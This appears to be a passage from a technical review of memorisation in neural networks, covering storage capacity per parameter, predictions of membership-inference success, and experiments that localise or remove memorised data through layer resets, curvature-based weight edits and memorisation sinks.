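Once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, adding more data reduces the average amount stored per example. If a model that can hold 35,700 random sequences of 704 bits each trains on 357,000 of them, it can store an average of only about 70 bits per sequence.

Morris and colleagues found a similar decline with web text. As the training set approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on unseen text rose, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded capacity. One explanation is that a model without room for each example has to store patterns that many examples share.

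In the web text, sequences with rare words were memorised most, and 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Memorisation scores in image classifiers are likewise highest for unusual images.

Capacity also limits how much a large model can retain from one pass. The average effect of a single exposure in OLMo 2 was 0.022 nats, or 0.032 bits, per token. If the model had retained that much from each of its 4 trillion pretraining tokens, the total would be about 35 times the estimated capacity of a billion-parameter model. Most of these effects must therefore fade, which fits the forgetting that researchers measured directly.

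### Predicting membership inference

Morris and colleagues used the ratio of dataset size to capacity to predict how well a loss threshold can identify members. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of members found. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing in their tests. Their formula is

F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ σ(c₂(r + c₃)))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and r is dataset size divided by capacity. (The published formula has this ratio upside down, which would make membership inference easier as the dataset grows.) The fitted constants are 1.34, −0.034 and −33.14. They reproduce the published predictions if r is the number of training sequences per thousand parameters. They then tested the formula on two larger models.

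| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions were accurate at the extremes but up to 9 points too high in the middle. With 64-token sequences, an F1 of 0.55 corresponds to only about 7 training tokens per parameter. Developers now typically use 100 or more, and at that ratio the formula predicts that a loss threshold does no better than guessing on the average example.

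The prediction does not cover tests with reference models or examples that are memorised much more than average. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives an F1 of 0.50 for a loss threshold, but LiRA still did better than chance on language models trained at that ratio.

### A much lower estimate from random labels

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained small transformers on inputs of four random tokens, each with a random label, much like the random-label experiments on image classifiers. Their figure is less than a quarter of the one Morris and colleagues found, and several differences between the experiments could help explain the gap.

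| | Morris and colleagues | Song and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 100,000 to 20 million | About 5,600 to 20,700 |
| Predictions per example | 64 tokens | 1 label |
| Information per example | 704 bits | 6.8 bits |
| Training steps | 1 million | Fewer than 100,000 |
| Examples per step | 2,048 | 512 |

The reason may be the structure of the task. A model that recognises a 64-token sequence from its first few tokens can then predict all the rest, but in Song and Ye's task, recognising an input lets it predict only one label. The smaller number of possible labels is probably not the reason, because Morris and colleagues still measured about 3.5 bits per parameter when they reduced the vocabulary to 128 tokens, which carry 7 bits each.

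Regularisation is another likely cause. Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay. At their settings, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, so the contribution of an update faded over roughly 1,000 steps unless later updates renewed it. Small weights can also keep the logits small, which prevents the model from becoming confident in labels it has memorised. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on an untrained base network whose output scale kept every token's probability below about 2%. Adding a single trainable number to scale the logits raised this to 3.23 bits.

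Song and Ye also stopped training when the loss had not improved for 100 epochs. Shorter training lowers the measured capacity, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments, stopping at 16,000 steps instead of 256,000 reduced it by only 14–34%. The scoring also differs slightly, because Song and Ye subtract bits when a model gives the correct label less probability than random guessing would, while Tan and colleagues count poorly predicted sequences as zero.

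Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage their models achieved, not an upper limit for the architecture. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the task and training procedure as well as the network, and the 3.6 figure may not apply to every transformer.

### Choosing the reference model

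With ordinary text, the number of memorised bits also depends on the reference model. If a passage takes 150 bits to encode with the target model, its unintended memorisation is 50 bits when the reference model takes 200, 20 bits when it takes 170, and 0 when it takes 140.

Morris and colleagues tried two kinds of reference model. One had the same number of parameters as the target but was trained on the whole dataset. The other was the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation text, and it could be much larger than the target. With the larger reference, measured memorisation first rose as the target's training set grew. It then fell as the target began to generalise, because the target's predictions were on average worse than the larger model's.

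Both reference models had trained on data that included the target model's training set. If a reference model has itself memorised part of a passage, it needs fewer bits to encode that passage, so the estimate of the target's memorisation is too low. A reference model trained on everything except the passage would avoid this, and the bits the target saved relative to it would then be a leave-one-out memorisation score based on loss.

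A reference trained on different material can cause the opposite error. If the target has trained on thousands of physics papers and the reference only on general web pages, the target will probably need fewer bits than the reference for a physics paper that neither has trained on. The formula will then count the difference as memorisation. This is why held-out arXiv papers showed gains in the OLMo 2 experiment.

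Random strings avoid these problems because their true distribution is known, but a pretrained model initially needs more bits than necessary to encode them. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B started at an average of 1,068 bits for a random sequence that carries 704, because it had been pretrained on ordinary text. Training therefore had to save an average of 364 bits per sequence before the measure showed any memorisation.

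## Separating memorisation from generalisation inside the network

If a network stored what it had memorised in particular weights, researchers could delete those weights and measure how much of its extra confidence on training data disappeared. They could also remove private or copyrighted text from a model without retraining it. Researchers have partly managed this, but mostly in small networks or with errors deliberately added to the training data. Memorised material that resembles ordinary data seems harder to remove without affecting what else the network has learned.

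### The last layer

Feldman and Zhang found far less memorisation when they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 than when they trained whole networks. They retrained this layer on random subsets of CIFAR-100 to save computation, and just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for whole networks. This was despite the last layer turning the network's internal features into logits and having more than 200,000 weights, or about four per training image.

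The retrained classifiers, built on frozen layers that had already trained on every image, reached 75.8% test accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the original network. Feldman and Zhang conclude that an atypical image's features are already close to those of other images in its class when they reach the last layer, so a new last layer can classify the image correctly without training on it. This shows that most of the memorisation happened before the last layer, but it doesn't show which earlier layers were responsible.

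### Layers and neurons

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reviews several studies of image classifiers that placed memorisation in the deeper layers. In one experiment, resetting the final layers to their weights from earlier in training undid the memorisation. Maini, Mozer and colleagues disagree in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They trained networks on images with 10% wrong labels and reset one layer at a time. The networks fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30, yet resetting a single layer to its weights from before epoch 30 usually did not make them forget the wrong labels.

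They also reset single layers to their random starting weights and retrained them on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, although the reset layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce those labels.

Maini and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers. For a given image, they repeatedly removed the neuron that mattered most to its label and least to other images, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons came from many layers, mostly the same ones for both groups.

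These few neurons may not be devoted to memorisation. The network probably predicts a wrong label by a smaller margin than a correct one, so removing fewer neurons would be enough to change the prediction, wherever the label was stored. However, removing the neurons for a wrong label did less damage to other images, which suggests that they were at least more specialised.

### Splitting an arithmetic network

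In networks trained on photographs or text, it is hard to tell which weights implement a general rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used arithmetic because the rule is known. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and gave some of these pairs random wrong answers. Each hidden neuron has one set of weights for the first number (u), one for the second (v) and one for the possible answers (w).

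They split each trained network in three steps:

1. Score every neuron. One score measures how closely the output weights follow a regular wave, since networks that learn modular addition use such waves. The other score, neuron strength, assumes nothing about the task. It is the largest contribution that the neuron could make to any answer, max|w| × (max|u| + max|v|).
2. Add neurons in order from the highest score down, and keep the number that gives the best accuracy on held-out pairs. These neurons form the generalisation subnetwork.
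3. Add neurons from the lowest score up until they reproduce a chosen share of the wrong answers. These form the memorisation subnetwork.

In wide networks, the two subnetworks had no neurons in common. The stopping rule in step 3 guarantees the memorisation subnetwork's accuracy on wrong answers, so a better test of whether the split is clean is how well the generalisation subnetwork does on new pairs. It did better than the full network, especially when few of the training answers were wrong, but the improvement was limited.

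Liu and Lu got much better results by splitting each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies. They kept only the strongest frequency in the output weights and the same frequency in the input weights. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost always right on new pairs. The discarded frequencies reproduced most of the wrong answers but did poorly on new pairs. The network had therefore learned the rule, but its memorised answers hid this in its output.

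Filtering only the neurons in the generalisation subnetwork worked far less well than filtering all of them, so the other neurons must also have encoded part of the rule. The same neurons were apparently used for both memorisation and generalisation.

A similar filter on a transformer, keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, reduced the share of wrong training answers it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. Accuracy on correct training answers fell only to 98.1%, and accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. But the filter works because researchers know what the rule for modular addition looks like in the weights, and nobody has a comparable description for recognising cats or predicting English text.

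### What the Fisher matrix measures

A network may also store information in directions, meaning combinations of weights that change together in fixed proportions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, look for these with the Fisher information matrix:

F = average over inputs x of Σ p(c|x) s(c) s(c)ᵀ

The sum is over the classes c, and s(c) is the gradient of ln p(c|x) with respect to the weights. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the predicted probabilities change by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in that direction. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, not the true labels.

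F is an average of one matrix per example, so a direction that matters to many examples gets a larger eigenvalue than one that matters just as much to only one example. Suppose a network has 50,000 training images, and one direction has a sensitivity of 1 on every image, while another has a sensitivity of 1,000 on one mislabelled image and 0 on the rest. Their average sensitivities are 1 and 0.02. This is why a memorised example can have high curvature when measured alone, as in input-loss curvature proxies, while the directions the network uses to memorise it have low curvature on average.

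To suppress memorised information in one layer with weights w, Bernstein and colleagues keep only the part of w that lies along the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues:

new w = (u₁·w)u₁ + (u₂·w)u₂ + … + (uₖ·w)uₖ

They then recalculate the network's normalisation statistics and measure its accuracy without training it again.

### Noise images and wrong labels

Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a 20-layer ResNet until it fitted everything. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so no number of directions separated the two.

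In a second network, they gave 10% of the ordinary images wrong labels. Keeping the leading directions of some layers again reduced accuracy on the wrong labels more than on the correct ones. The network also gave the mislabelled images their true labels much more often than chance. But the result depended on which images they used to calculate F. With only correctly labelled images, the separation was clear in a late convolutional layer and across the whole network. With a sample of the full training set, it was still present in the first layer, but was much weaker in the late layer and broke down across the whole network. The method therefore works best when the correct labels are already known.

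The idea that some directions are shared and others are specific to single examples also fits the results for noise images better than those for wrong labels. In the noise experiment, ordinary images contributed most to the leading directions, and noise images contributed most to the trailing ones. In the network trained with some wrong labels, correctly labelled and mislabelled images contributed in the same ratio across all directions.

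Even the noise images shared some directions. Bernstein and colleagues calculated F for one noise image and removed its nine leading directions. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on ordinary training images stayed at 100%. The same edit for one mislabelled image lowered accuracy on the whole set of wrong labels only to 99.8%.

They also tested a small transformer that first learned to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt, then memorised the problems in its training set and became worse at new ones. Keeping only the leading directions of one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new problems but made the model worse at the memorised ones. The same edit in any other layer made it worse at both.

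*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on random binary sequences and also found that feed-forward layers seemed to store the memories of a particular dataset. The attention layers carried information about which sequence the model was processing. Training on some random sequences helped the models memorise new ones in fewer repetitions. Memorisation is therefore partly a general skill, which makes it harder to divide a network into a part that memorises and a part that generalises.

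### When removal improves accuracy

Bernstein and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Each example has r useful features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model can use the barcodes to fit errors in the labels of its n training examples. If someone sets the barcode weights to zero after training, the expected squared error on new data falls by

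σ² × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 200 barcodes, the reduction is about a quarter of σ².

This assumes that we know which features are barcodes. If we have to find them from the eigenvectors, a weak but useful feature can get mixed in with the barcodes, so removing the low-eigenvalue directions can remove useful information too. Keeping all the directions is best when few labels are wrong, but when more are wrong, keeping an intermediate number gives the lowest error.

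### Editing a language model

The exact Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight in the layer, which makes it impractical for large models. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces the full matrix with two much smaller ones, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. They kept the highest-curvature components of the weights and removed the rest. They did this in three late feed-forward layers of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and in two layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong.

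| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: memorised training passages reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Language model: memorised quotations reproduced exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Language model: perplexity on unseen text | 19.04 | 22.84 |
| Image model: wrong labels predicted | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Image model: true labels predicted for the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Image model: validation accuracy | 67.0% | 71.7% |

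Removing memorised labels improved the image model's generalisation, but the edit to the language model raised its loss on unseen text by about 0.18 nats per token. This figure follows from the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss.

The damage varied by task. The edited language model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions asked without a source text and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It recalled common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the rarest type, the heads of companies, fell by 78%.

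Low-curvature directions therefore contain more than copied passages. Rare facts may be like the weak features in the barcode model, useful but affecting too few examples to have much average curvature. This fits Feldman's argument that a network cannot always distinguish rare but useful examples from useless ones. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or used a precise method that few other tasks need.

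It is also unclear how much the language-model result depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit that removed the smallest components of the weight matrices (found by singular value decomposition) without using any data. It did about as well as the curvature-based edit, reducing exact reproduction of training passages to 3.0% and of quotations to 17.5%, with a perplexity of 22.49. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the image model, where the simpler edit recovered 58.9% of the true labels and raised validation accuracy only to 67.8%.

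Exact reproduction is also a strict test, because a model can fail it while still reproducing part of the text. After the curvature edit, the model's output matched the training text for an average of 6.6 tokens, or 13.3 when the researchers shifted the position of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

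### Neurons reserved for memorisation

Another approach is to train the network to store what it memorises in known neurons. Maini and colleagues did this with example-tied dropout, which keeps some neurons always active and assigns each training image a few others that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off all the assigned neurons.

| Dataset | Correct training labels: before → after | Wrong training labels: before → after | Test accuracy: before → after |
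|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the CIFAR-10 network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, and some were errors in the original dataset. Images of these kinds have high memorisation scores.

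*Memorization Sinks* extends the method to language models, but first tests whether researchers can find memorised text in normally trained ones. These models were trained on 20,000 children's stories, with 100 texts repeated 128 times. The repeated texts were ordinary stories in some models and included random tokens in others. Removing the neurons most responsible for the repeated texts harmed predictions on new text more when the repeated texts were ordinary stories. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model, gradient descent is biased towards memorising by reusing the features needed for general prediction.

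Simply assigning repeated text to separate neurons did not solve this. When one group of neurons learned only from repeated stories and the other group only from the remaining stories, the model predicted new text worse than a normally trained one. Removing the first group made the predictions even worse, because the second group had come to depend on it.

Memorisation sinks allow most neurons to learn from all the text. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were always active, and each story also activated a fixed selection from the remaining 30%. Training on other stories changes these extra neurons less often, so memorised text builds up there instead of in the shared neurons. The method needs a label that identifies repeats of the same text. It still worked when 10% of these labels were wrong, but much less well when 50% were wrong.

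These methods show that a network can learn to keep much of its memorised data separate without losing accuracy on new data, but the experiments on repeated stories suggest that ordinary networks often don't keep it separate.

### Effect on the confidence gap

Most of these studies measured accuracy or exact reproduction, so they give only indirect evidence about confidence. Removing planted errors can also leave most of the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy in place. Bernstein and colleagues trained a network with noise images, and it reached 100% accuracy on ordinary training images and 84.3% on test images. When they suppressed the noise images through the first layer, both figures stayed near their maximum, so the gap must still have been about 16 points. The average memorisation score nearly equals this gap, so the network still depended on many individual photographs.

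Example-tied dropout had a larger effect on ordinary images. When Maini and colleagues switched off the assigned neurons on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between correctly labelled training images and test images fell from 20.6 to 8.1 points. Nearly three quarters of the reduction came from lower training accuracy and the rest from higher test accuracy.

*Memorization Sinks* gives the most direct evidence because it compares losses. In language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, normal training made the loss on repeated stories about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Training with sinks and then removing them closed at least half of this gap. The loss on unseen stories stayed close to that of normal training, so the drop in confidence was specific to the training data.

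Closing half of a gap in loss can still leave a large difference in confidence. Suppose a normally trained model has a loss of 2 nats per token on unseen stories and 0.01 on repeated ones, which correspond to typical confidences of 0.14 and 0.99. If removing the sinks raises the loss on repeated stories to 1 nat, typical confidence on them falls to 0.37, well above the 0.14 on unseen stories.

A comparable test for edits to trained models would measure average confidence on training and unseen examples before and after the edit. It would also need to adjust the temperature each time, because deleting part of the weights can shrink all the logits and so narrow the confidence gap without removing any memories.
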